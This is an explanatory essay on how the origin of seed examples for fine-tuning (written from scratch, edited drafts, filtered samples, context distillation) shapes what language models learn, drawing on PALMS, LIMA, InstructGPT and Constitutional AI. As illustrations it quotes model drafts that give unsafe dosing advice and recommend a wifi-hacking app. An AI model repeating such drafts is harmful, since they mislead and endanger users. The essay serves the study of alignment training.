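# How the origin of seed examples in instruction and alignment data affects what models learn

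## Seed examples and the ways of making them

A seed example is a prompt paired with an answer that developers use to teach a language model how to respond. They either train the model on the pair directly or use it as a pattern for producing more training data. Seed examples can teach skills, such as summarising a letter, and they can also teach values. For example, a company that wants its model to refuse dangerous requests will usually train it on answers that refuse them. A writer can compose an answer without seeing any model output, or can correct one the model produced. The two methods produce different text even when the writers know the subject equally well.

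### The basic terms

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

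Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text and often does little else. In their textbook's chapter on later training, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) reprint a failure from early work with GPT. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity.

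Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same next-token training on prompts paired with answers that the developers want. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model being trained, called the target model, gave to the desired token. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. A desired token with a probability of 0.44 has a loss of 0.82, and one with a probability of 0.08 has a loss of 2.53.

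A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the prompt is a question about what malaria is. The better answer includes a quotation from a public health agency, and the worse one amounts to "I don't know."

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, adjusted for length. It is the nth root of the inverse of the text's probability, where n is the number of tokens. In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the two-token continuation "all the" has a perplexity of about 1.7. Two tokens with a probability of 0.01 each would have a perplexity of 100. Low perplexity means that the text is close to what the model would have produced itself.

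Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions rather than scoring one text. *Definitions*, in the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the formula as KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)], summed over every possible outcome x. Suppose a model opens its answers with "Yes" or "No" equally often before training, and with "No" nine times in ten afterwards. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.37, while that of the old from the new is 0.51. Because the value depends on the direction of comparison, Lambert withdrew the word "distance" for it in *Q&A 2*, part of a course on the book, though he granted that training teams use "KL distance" loosely for how much a model has changed.

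Text sampled from the target model is on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy. Strictly, on-policy text comes from the model at its current point in training. The RLHF Book notes that people who work on preference training use "on-policy" more loosely, for text from the same version of the model before that training began.

### Two uses of a seed

Some seeds go straight into SFT. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on only 80 question-and-answer pairs. Jurafsky and Martin report an experiment by Bianchi and colleagues in which adding just 500 safety examples to a large instruction dataset substantially reduced harmful output. The exact wording of seeds used this way matters because training makes the model more likely to produce those words.

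Other seeds go to a generator, a model that reads a few of them and produces new examples of the same kind. Self-Instruct, for instance, used 175 human-written tasks to generate 52,000 instructions, according to *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning*. The target model may never train on the seeds' own words. The seeds then affect it only through what the generator picked up from them, which could be their topic, format, length or phrasing habits. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says that human data usually gets progress started and synthetic data (output from a model) scales it up.

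### Four origins

Different ways of making a seed example can produce different answers to the same question. Suppose a user asks, "Can I take twice the dose if the pain is bad?" The target model's draft, the answer sampled from it before anyone changes it, gives dangerous advice: "Yes, a double dose is fine if the pain is bad." A reviser, the person or model that edits a draft, makes a minimal edit, changing only what the fault requires: "No, a double dose is not safe even if the pain is bad." Another writer, who has not seen the draft, writes a from-scratch example: "Please keep to the dose on the label; a pharmacist can suggest something stronger."

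Nine of the thirteen words in the edited answer come from the draft, in the same order. The edited answer also follows the draft in giving a verdict on doubling and then repeating the user's condition. It omits the referral because the draft had none to correct, so a user in pain learns what to avoid but gets no help with the pain. The from-scratch answer, however, never says outright that doubling the dose is unsafe.

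A developer could also get a usable answer without rewriting one. One way is to sample twenty answers to the question and keep one that warns against doubling. An answer that passes such a test and is kept unchanged is a filtered sample. Another way is to put an instruction such as "Answer as a cautious pharmacist would" before the question, sample an answer, and train on the question and answer without the instruction.

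| Origin | Who writes the answer | What text it starts from | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From-scratch example | A person, or a model other than the target | The prompt, perhaps with guidelines or an outline | A person's time for the whole answer, or a small fee to run a model |
| Edited example | The target model first, then a reviser | The target model's draft | Sampling, plus the time to find and fix the fault |
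| Filtered sample | The target model | The prompt | Several samples per prompt, plus a test or a judge |
| Answer sampled under a removed instruction | The target model | The prompt plus an extra instruction | Writing the instruction once, plus sampling |

Large human-written collections have needed many contributors. Jurafsky and Martin cite Aya, for which 3,000 volunteers wrote 204,000 prompt-and-answer pairs in 65 languages, and *AlpaGasus* (2023) describes Dolly, 15,000 pairs from more than 5,000 contributors at the software company Databricks. Solaiman and Dennison hired a professional writer for their 80 answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. An answer counts as written from scratch if its writer did not start from the target model's draft, so the writer can also be a stronger model. Using a model costs much less. Alpaca, an early model trained this way, learned from 52,000 examples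 that a version of GPT-3.5 wrote for less than 500 dollars, or about a cent each.

Human editing can be expensive. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), Chen, Scheurer and colleagues hired people to fix incorrect Python programs written by a code model. The workers had to copy each faulty program and make the fewest edits that would get it through its tests. The researchers discarded any repair whose edits exceeded half the length of the longer program. Pay averaged 23 dollars a sample, and the work took 27 minutes. Those figures include writing an explanation of the fault, so they overstate the cost of the edit alone, and the cost of editing prose may differ. Still, compared with Alpaca's cent per answer, they suggest that the cost depends more on whether a human does the work than on whether the work starts from a draft. A model can also do the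 revising. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model revises its own answers against written principles.

Editors tend to keep much of the original text, even when editing ordinary prose. *HelpSteer3* (2025), a collection of human feedback and edits on model responses, notes that the edits preserve most of the initial tokens. A model trained to imitate those editors often returned the original response unchanged.

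Filtering is inexpensive per judgement when an AI does the judging. Lambert puts an AI judgement of which answer is better at under a cent per prompt, compared with one to ten dollars or more for a human one. But the AI judge may need a reference answer to judge by. In *Post-training an LLM for RAG?* (2025), which concerns models that answer from retrieved documents, the researchers sampled several candidate answers for each question and ran them through a knockout tournament, because the judge struggled to compare many at once. The judge was given a reference answer, which someone had already paid for. A weak filter can also pass bad answers. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) reports that on ECQA, a question-answering dataset, many drafts passed as correct without sound reasoning, and a model trained on those drafts did worse than one trained on the dataset's own answers.

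Sampling under an instruction and then removing it goes back at least to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which calls it context distillation. A long prompt takes up space every time the model runs, so the paper trains the model to behave without the prompt as it did with it. The loss is the KL divergence KL(p₀(X|C)‖p(X)), where p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt, X is the text that follows and p is the model in training. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) points out that teacher and student start as the same model, so the student learns only from the difference between their inputs. Answers sampled this way don't fit the term "on-policy" neatly, because the target model produced them but might hardly ever have done so given the question alone.

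Datasets often combine these methods. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) sampled answers under added instructions, such as to leave important decisions to humans, and removed the instructions before training. They also filtered the answers, discarding every transcript in which the model took the unethical option on offer. For another dataset, they sampled answers under an added instruction and then had the model rewrite them.

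### What "origin" mixes together

When edited answers beat human-written ones, or the reverse, the two sets may differ in at least three ways: the author, the starting text, and the choice of prompts.

An example's author and its starting text are easy to confuse, because usually a person or a model writes the example from scratch. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), however, models edited solutions that humans had written. The models were told to keep the original text and only insert reasoning steps, but the edited solutions were shorter on average, apparently because the models cut repetition. Training on them raised accuracy slightly, up to the level of a baseline without reasoning training. This result is hard to classify as evidence about "human data" or "model data".

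*Beemo* (2024), a benchmark built on prompts from a human-written instruction set, has a cleaner design. It gives several answers to each prompt: the original human answer, a model's answer, an expert's edit of the model's answer, and another model's edit of that same answer. The two edits share a starting text but have different revisers. The human answer and the expert's edit differ in starting text, but both come from people, though not necessarily equally skilled ones. *Beemo* does not train a target model on these texts, but a training experiment would need a similar design to separate the effect of the author from that of the starting text.

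The starting text leaves a measurable trace in the finished example. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* took answers from two target models, Mistral and Llama 2, changed them as little as possible, and found that the edited answers had lower perplexity than the reference answers on every dataset. The researchers expected the logic and detail of the edited answers to be worse than what GPT-4 would write directly, so the comparison with GPT-4's answers probably varies quality as well as familiarity.

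Prompt choice is the easiest of the three to overlook. Chen and colleagues collected repairs only for tasks on which the code model had never produced a correct program. The model had solved 67% of the tasks at least once, so the repairs cover roughly the hardest third. Filtering keeps only tasks the model sometimes solves, because it needs a correct draft to keep. A developer who trains one model on edits and another on filtered samples is therefore also training them on different tasks, unless someone has matched the prompts. Solaiman and Dennison first chose 80 prompts, 70 on broad topics and 10 in categories where the model had done badly, and then commissioned the answers. In principle, they could have commissioned edited answers to the same prompts.

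Selecting among examples can affect how well a model performs, even when who wrote them and what they say stay the same. *AlpaGasus* used a model to score the human-written Dolly pairs and kept only the 2,996 that reached the threshold, without editing them. A model trained on those pairs did better than one trained on all 15,000.

For the painkiller question, a fair comparison would have one pharmacist answer the same prompt twice, once by correcting the model's draft and once without seeing it. The corrected answer would need the referral it lacks, and the answer written from scratch would need a plain "no". Suppose a panel of doctors then could not choose between them, although only the corrected one still contained most of the model's own sentence. Would it still matter where the answers came from?

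## Writing examples from scratch to express an ideal

Solaiman and Dennison commissioned the 80 answers for a method they call PALMS. The method is meant to start with a statement of how the model ought to behave and end with text that shows the behaviour, whereas an editor starts with something the model wrote and looks for faults in it. However, the researchers' instructions to writers describe rewriting an existing answer.

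### How PALMS built its dataset

Solaiman and Dennison first chose eight sensitive topics, including health, terrorism, relationships and political opinion, then wrote a position statement for each. For example, the model should not diagnose conditions or prescribe treatment, and it should treat standards of beauty and likeability as subjective and oppose unhealthy ones. They based the positions on US and international human rights law, which they describe as the perspective they felt able to model. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), also cites Western movements for equality, such as the US civil rights movement, as a basis.

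Seventy of the prompts were broad questions on subjects such as history, science and government policy, including one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", targeted the weak topics. For each of these ten, the researchers outlined the answer they wanted, and the hired writer worked from the outline. The broad questions had no outlines, but the researchers checked the answers and changed them where they strayed from the positions. The model trained only on the questions and answers, not the outlines.

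The researchers settled on 70 examples after a pilot in which they fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on a growing number of answers they had written themselves. The model's punctuation, its success in answering the question and how closely its answers matched the length of the training answers all levelled off at around 60 examples, so they set out to collect 70. The ten targeted examples apparently came later, in the single round of revision after the first evaluation. The three pilot measures track how quickly the model picked up the form of the answers and have little to do with values.

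Fine-tuning took only about 40 updates, as the model went through the 80 examples twice in batches of four. Answer tokens had full weight in the loss, and question tokens had a tenth of that.

Each model answered 40 new questions, five per topic, three times each. Three raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position statement, without knowing which model had produced it. By the researchers' count, 34 of the 40 questions had no similar question in the training set.

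### What the 80 answers changed

The ratings rose on every topic, though by very different amounts. These are the averages for the largest model:

| Topic | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
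| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

Each average covers only 15 answers, so small differences between topics mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is harder to dismiss. Solaiman and Dennison published five of their ten targeted examples. Two are about beauty and likeability, the topic that gained most, and none is about terrorism or sex. Terrorism had the highest starting score, but health started almost as high and gained more than a point. My best guess is that the positions carried over best to questions similar to the examples, although the five unpublished examples could contradict this.

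Training on the 80 answers had a stronger effect on larger models. The largest model's answers were the most toxic of any size before this training and the least toxic after it, as measured by Perspective, an automatic scorer that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The raters' scores also rose with model size.

To check whether any well-written text would have helped, the researchers trained control models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, with lengths drawn from the same distribution as the 80 answers. The toxicity of the control models fell between that of the untrained models and that of the models trained on the answers. Good prose therefore seems to explain part of the improvement, and Solaiman and Dennison credit the rest to the values in the dataset. But the snippets also differ from the answers in that they don't answer questions. For example, one reports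 that demand for bird's nest soup threatens swiftlets, and another that the Federal Reserve has raised interest rates. All 40 test prompts were questions, so the models trained on the answers had practice that the control models lacked. A model trained on the 70 broad answers alone would have made a closer comparison. The researchers suggest a different comparison, using a dataset written to express the opposite values.

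Training did little damage to other abilities. The largest model's scores changed by less than one percentage point on 11 of 18 tests of arithmetic, trivia and language, according to the researchers' full table (their summary counts 12). The largest drop was about two points, in six-digit addition.

Some side effects were stranger. The researchers had each model complete phrases such as "People would describe her as" 800 times and recorded the most common descriptive word. For Muslims, the largest model's top word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", which the researchers count as a new bias. One smaller trained model's top word for Jewish people was "Intelligence", and another's top word for women was "Tomboy". Some old associations also survived, and the smallest trained model's top word for Muslims was still "Terrorism". None of these results was a goal in the position statements,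 so eighty answers can shift a model's associations in ways their writer didn't consider.

### How far the answers were from scratch

The guidelines for the PALMS writers begin, "You will be given an answer to a question." Writers had to make that answer "encyclopedic", meaning factually correct, between 100 and 400 words long, and free of anecdotes, contractions and the first person. Solaiman and Dennison do not say where the given answers came from. If they came from GPT-3, PALMS is evidence about editing model outputs rather than writing examples from scratch.

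GPT-3 is a plausible candidate, among at least three, because its answers before fine-tuning have the faults that the guidelines prohibit. It began an answer about when to propose marriage with "I get asked this question all the time," and it answered a question about race and prisons as a man who had been through the system himself. But people on internet forums also write this way, so the prohibitions fit human answers equally well.

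The researchers are another possible source. One of them wrote the samples for their first attempt at the method. The trained model's output was about as poor as those samples, so they hired a professional writer. Rewriting the samples would have been a natural first job for that writer.

Alternatively, a customer may have supplied the 70 broad questions and their answers. OpenAI developed the process while working on a customer's request for respectful behaviour, and a data policy kept the researchers from sharing the questions and answers. That restriction would make sense if they came from a customer, but it is far from proof that they did.

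The ten targeted answers seem closer to being written from scratch. Each had its own outline, and three of the five published ones have fewer than 100 words, below the minimum in the rewriting guidelines. But their questions came from observed failures, so even a writer who had never seen the model's draft could be correcting its mistakes.

So PALMS is a weaker example of idealised writing than it first appears, because the ten answers that most clearly express an ideal also target known faults, and the reported models were trained on these ten plus 70 answers of uncertain origin.

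### LIMA and the style hypothesis

PALMS showed that a small dataset could change how a model answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation in *LIMA*. According to their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from its original training on huge amounts of text, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a modest number of examples should be enough, because style takes much less teaching than knowledge.

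They tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. The researchers wrote only 200 of the answers. Another 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. All of these count as from-scratch examples, but a Stack Exchange user explaining a bug in 2015 wasn't trying to express the ideal of an AI assistant. The researchers applied that ideal when they selected and edited the examples. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were too short, too long, in the first person or dependent on other answers, and they replaced wikiHow's usual opening, "This article", with "The following answer".

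Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The comparison used these systems as they were in April 2023. LIMA also tended to beat a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. When the researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves, they rated half excellent and found that six failed to meet the prompt's requirements.

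The results fit the hypothesis but are a weak test of it. Someone comparing two answers sees tone and layout immediately and may never check the facts, so this kind of comparison favours a model that has learned style well. The comparison with Alpaca also changes several things at once, since LIMA's answers came from people and Alpaca's from a version of GPT-3.5, and the two datasets differ in prompts, length and size.

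Zhou and colleagues ran more tightly controlled comparisons on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, using ChatGPT to grade helpfulness from 1 to 6. Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to sixteenfold brought no improvement, but training on 2,000 filtered examples beat training on 2,000 unfiltered ones by half a point. The filter removed both low-rated answers and answers in the wrong style, so either change could explain the gain. Training on Stack Exchange examples also produced better results than training on wikiHow examples. The researchers attribute this to Stack Exchange's more varied questions, though they acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways.

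The most persuasive evidence for the hypothesis may be a small result about conversation. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in six of ten tests. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained it again, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The model could probably already do most of what conversation requires and learned from the dialogues when to do it, since 30 examples seem too few to teach the skill from nothing.

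### Demonstrations for InstructGPT

OpenAI had already used human-written answers on a larger scale to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors to write "demonstrations", or answers that show the desired behaviour, for about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from users of earlier models, but the contractors had to write the first ones themselves because users of the original GPT-3 rarely phrased their requests as instructions.

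Ouyang and colleagues ranked the qualities they wanted the contractors' examples to show. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, contractors put helpfulness first in the training data, but raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The researchers acknowledge that the ideal used in training, though well specified, was not quite the one they cared about most.

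Raters preferred the model trained on demonstrations to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. They also preferred it to two versions of GPT-3, each trained on about a million examples from either FLAN or T0, which are compilations of public language tasks. In head-to-head comparisons, the FLAN version won 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%. However, the demonstrations had a big advantage because of their prompts. Public datasets lean towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification, while more than half of customer requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

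Training on 13,000 written answers left the model with plenty of room for improvement. In the next stage, the contractors ranked several answers sampled from the researchers' own models, and the researchers used those rankings to train the model further. Raters preferred the result to the model trained on demonstrations alone. This doesn't show that a model learns more from a ranked sample than from a written answer, because the extra stage added more data and used a different training method.

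### What else a writer brings in

When a writer composes an example to express a value, the model also trains on the example's wording, length and structure. In PALMS, the training answer on beauty remarks that each person has a different standard, then goes through what some people, other people and "still others" look for. When asked a different question, who the most beautiful person is, the trained model replied that each person has their own perception of beauty and went through some people, other people and "still others" in the same order. Raters were scoring agreement with the position that beauty is subjective, and the output matched that position, but it also reproduced the structure of the training answer.

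Examples written from scratch also reflect the writer's judgement. One of the targeted questions was "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" The outline for the answer is all about medicine, with instructions to send the person to a licensed professional and not to encourage essential oils. The published answer tells the person how to get help with an abusive partner and gives the number of a domestic violence hotline, but never mentions a doctor or the scar. Most readers would probably call this an improvement on the outline, and it agrees with the separate position statement on abuse. Still, it was the writer who decided to treat the question as one about abuse rather than medicine.

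Different writers working towards the same ideal can also produce different models. In the first attempt at PALMS, a researcher wrote the samples, and Solaiman and Dennison noticed that the trained model's answers were more biased and worse written than after the author changed. They did not investigate further, so this is an anecdote, but it is useful because the intended values presumably stayed the same.

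An answer's length also affects its influence, because a longer answer supplies more tokens to train on. LIMA includes 200 wikiHow articles, which average 1,811 tokens, and 200 answers written by the researchers, which average 334. By my arithmetic from those averages, wikiHow makes up more than half of all the answer text and the researchers' answers about a tenth. If every token counts equally in the loss, the articles have about five times as much influence as the answers the researchers wrote specifically to sound like an assistant.

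Zhou and colleagues began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question, and preliminary experiments suggested that this consistency improved the model. They also report that as few as six examples could determine whether the model was able to produce text with a complex structure.

Results from LIMA and InstructGPT suggest that how well a model predicts exactly what another human would have written is a poor measure of how well it has learned to answer. As Zhou and colleagues kept training LIMA, its perplexity on unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse while the quality of its own answers improved. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that the loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise after one pass through the data, yet raters preferred models trained for longer, and they trained for 16 passes.

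### Facts the model does not know

Writers also know things that the model doesn't. The PALMS guidelines told them to look up missing details online and encouraged them to include snippets from Wikipedia. If the style hypothesis is right, fine-tuning is a poor way to teach such facts. It may also encourage hallucination, because a model that learns to state facts it has no basis for might make a habit of it and confidently produce false information.

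In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues tested this with closed-book questions, which a model has to answer from memory. They varied the proportion of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned the new facts significantly more slowly than examples that agreed with what it already knew, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly with the number of new facts it learned. The experiment isolates familiarity better than most because it varies the share of unfamiliar facts rather than who wrote the answers.

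Because models learn unfamiliar facts slowly, a developer who stops training early should get the style of the examples before the model has absorbed many of those facts. By that reasoning, two passes over the data, as in PALMS, would be safer than InstructGPT's 16. InstructGPT did invent information less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%), but this was after the later training on rankings, and on tasks such as summarising, where the prompt supplies the facts. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions that a model must answer from memory.

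According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a trained model meets an unfamiliar question, its responses imitate the answers that accompanied unfamiliar examples in its training data. If so, a writer who answers obscure questions with precise names and dates would teach the model to tend to produce such details for anything obscure, whether or not it knows them. A writer who admits uncertainty on the same questions would teach the model to admit it too.

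More recent work suggests that learning new facts can also cause errors in another way. The same 2025 paper describes a finding by Sun and colleagues that once a model has learned a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The paper also notes that earlier studies were limited because they mostly used closed-book questions and mixed different types of knowledge in training. Its own experiments separate the types and extend to other tasks. This matters here because a seed example about values is seldom a trivia question, and the facts in it are incidental, like the hotline number in the answer about the scar.

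Whether that number counts as new depends on the model. Solaiman and Dennison trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 80 answers. The number appears on many web pages, so the largest model may well have learned it in pretraining, while the smallest probably hadn't. The same from-scratch answer can therefore teach style to one model and teach another to state facts it has no basis for. This might be part of why larger models gained more from PALMS, though nobody tested it.

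A developer can reduce the risk by choosing facts the model already knows. *Gradual Learning* (2024) reports that training on facts the model would probably answer correctly gave better test accuracy than training on everything, and preserved more of the model's earlier knowledge. Starting from the model's own draft is one way to get such facts, since its content came from the model. This is only a partial safeguard, because drafts contain falsehoods, and a reviser who corrects a false date may be adding a fact the model didn't know.

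## Editing the model's own answers

The reviser starts with a draft that the target model could already write, including its faults. Some revisers change one clause, while others replace almost every word. They may work from a comment on that particular draft or from a rule that covers thousands of drafts.

| Procedure | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human minimal edit | Prompt and draft, often with comments or failed tests | A person changes the faulty parts and leaves the rest | The draft with local repairs |
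| Written feedback, then revision | Prompt, draft and a person's comment | A model rewrites the draft to satisfy the comment | One or more new versions |
| Self-critique and revision | Prompt, draft and a written principle | The model criticises its own draft, then rewrites it | A version with less of what the principle forbids |
| Revision by a stronger model | Prompt, draft and rules | The stronger model corrects the draft or approves it | An answer that may contain facts the target model lacks |
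| User edit in deployment | A draft that the user asked for | The user changes it until it serves their purpose | The text the user kept |

### Human editors

For *HelpSteer3*, researchers at Nvidia had three to five readers each write a short comment on how helpful a response was. Someone from a separate pool then edited the response, using the three comments that agreed most closely in their overall verdict. Several comments are better than one because readers notice different faults even when they agree on how good a response is.

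Early in the project, many editors ignored the comments and made whatever changes they thought necessary. Editors later reworked these tasks, so the researchers had both a bad edit and a good edit of the same response in 3,274 cases. The responses were about 1,700 characters long, and on average the bad edits shortened them by 122 characters while the good ones lengthened them by 33. The researchers attributed the difference partly to effort, since deleting text is easier than writing it. Individual edits varied by hundreds of characters in both directions, so the change in length alone would not identify a bad edit.

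The subject also affects how much an editor changes. Edits to answers on general topics added 34 characters on average, while edits to coding answers added 782 to an original length of about 2,240. The researchers suggest that editors were adding comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. These edits are much freer than the minimal Python repairs that Chen and colleagues commissioned.

Meta collected human edits while gathering preference data for its Llama 3 models, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. Annotators held conversations with the models and compared two responses from different models at each turn. After choosing one, they could improve it by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix and letting it rewrite. Both kinds of revision are labeled "edited". Some prompts therefore have three ranked answers, with the edited answer above the chosen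 one and the chosen one above the rejected one.

Meta used all three answers to train a reward model, which scores responses. Meta then used the reward model to select the best of 10 to 30 new samples for each prompt, and these selected samples made up much of the SFT data. An editor's judgement could therefore affect Llama 3 even if the model never trained on the editor's own text.

Companies can collect edits from users instead of hiring editors. When someone asks an assistant for an email, changes the draft and sends it, the company that runs the assistant can, with permission, keep the request, the draft and the edited version. But users edit for their own purposes. They add facts the model couldn't have known, or cut a paragraph because they are in a hurry, and much of this would have counted as bad editing in *HelpSteer3*. A user who sends a draft unchanged may have approved it or may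 not have read it.

### Comments for a model to act on

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) asked people only for comments and left the rewriting to a model. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 first summarized Reddit posts. An annotator described the most important shortcoming of each summary, and the same model wrote five revisions based on the comment. The researchers then asked the model whether each revision was an improvement that used the comment, and kept the revision for which it gave "Yes" the highest probability.

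Finally, they trained GPT-3 on the posts and the chosen revisions, leaving out the drafts and comments. They could not fine-tune the version that had written the drafts, so the edited answers came from a closely related model rather than the one they trained.

The model was much more likely to fix the shortcoming an annotator had named in a summary when it was given the annotator's comment. It fixed the shortcoming 30.8% of the time without the comment and 49.6% of the time with it. Choosing the best of five revisions made with the comment raised this to 57.4%.

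The model that revises an answer must also be capable enough to act on a comment. In a separate test, the researchers gave models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific ones. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and no smaller model did so more than 8.2% of the time.

The kind of comment may matter as much as the reviser. In the team's earlier study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a model trained on revisions from only 100 comments beat the instruction-following model that wrote the drafts. In the 2023 study, one trained on revisions from 100 comments did worse than the drafting model. The researchers wrote the 2022 comments themselves, often describing what the summary should include, while crowd workers wrote the 2023 comments. The researchers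 suspect this explains much of the difference in results. A comment that lists what a good answer should contain is close to an outline, like the ones Solaiman and Dennison gave their writer, so the commenter has already done part of the writing.

### Constitutional AI's revision stage

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, removed the human comment as well. They wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain its objections, and they wanted to train it without people labelling answers as harmful. Their starting point was a model that human feedback had trained to be helpful and nothing else, so it would readily help with harmful requests. The first stage of the method works like this:

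1. The model receives a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer and writes a draft.
2. The researchers draw one of 16 written principles at random. Using its wording, they ask the model to identify what is harmful in the draft, and the model writes a critique.
3. They ask the model to rewrite the answer to remove the harmful content.
4. The revision replaces the draft and the process repeats with a newly drawn principle, for four rounds in total.

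In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the draft recommends an app. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revision strongly advises against the hacking for the same two reasons. The revision shares only one phrase with the draft, the one naming the neighbour's wifi. It counts as an edited example because it was made by revising a draft, but it keeps far less of that draft than the minimal edit of the painkiller answer does.

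The researchers used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful output. People had written 42,496 of them in earlier attempts to bait models, and a model generated the rest from examples. The revising model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers put sample critiques and revisions before each request.

They then trained a model on the prompts and revisions, leaving out the critiques. They started from a pretrained base model rather than the helpful model that had written the drafts. To preserve helpfulness, they also included 135,296 ordinary prompts in the training data, each with two answers from the helpful model. They trained on the data once.

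The paper gives two accounts of which revisions the researchers used to train the model. According to the introduction, they used the final ones, and Lambert's formula for the method follows this account. In it, a series of principles turns the draft y⁰ into y¹, y² and so on, and the training example is (x, yⁿ), the prompt with the last revision. According to the methods section, they used the revisions from every round. This seems more likely, because they also trained separate models on revisions up to and including the first, second, third and fourth. The training data would then contain 731,324 revisions, including early ones with harmful content that a later round removed.

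To track the effect of each revision, Bai and colleagues scored the answers with preference models they had trained on human comparisons to predict which answer people would favour. The harmlessness score rose with every revision, as did the score from a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The score for helpfulness alone fell. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm and that later improvements were harder to see. They warn that the scores are less reliable at high values, where the later revisions fall.

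The critiques mattered less than the method's design suggests. They often contained inaccurate or exaggerated criticisms, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. Asking for a revision directly, without a critique, worked noticeably worse for small models but about as well for large ones. Adding more principles didn't raise the harmlessness score, though the researchers value the variety that more principles bring to the answers. For large models, most of the correction probably came from the request to rewrite, which told the model what kind of content to remove.

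Crowd workers judged the model trained on revisions less harmful than the helpful model that wrote the drafts, but more harmful than a model trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They found it less helpful than either of those models. The researchers intended this stage mainly as preparation for a second one, in which they use a model to compare pairs of answers and then train the target model on the resulting scores with reinforcement learning (RL).

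### An instruction instead of an edit

In context distillation, the developer samples an answer with an instruction in the prompt, then removes the instruction before training. Like editing, this replaces the answer the model would have given without the instruction, but the developer doesn't change the sampled text.

Suppose a model mentions a pharmacist in 5 of every 100 answers to the painkiller question, and in 80 of every 100 when instructed to answer as a cautious pharmacist would. Training on the answers given with the instruction makes the model more likely to give a kind of answer it already gave occasionally. These answers resemble edited ones because they stay close to what the model would write. But the model wrote every word of them, whereas an edited answer contains the reviser's words at exactly the points that needed correcting.

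An answer sampled under an instruction doesn't have to follow a draft, so it can easily include the referral that the minimal edit left out. But the developer writes the instruction before seeing what the model gets wrong, so the instruction may not correct those mistakes. If the model has learned that a double dose is safe, its answer may still contain that error when it is instructed to respond as a cautious pharmacist.

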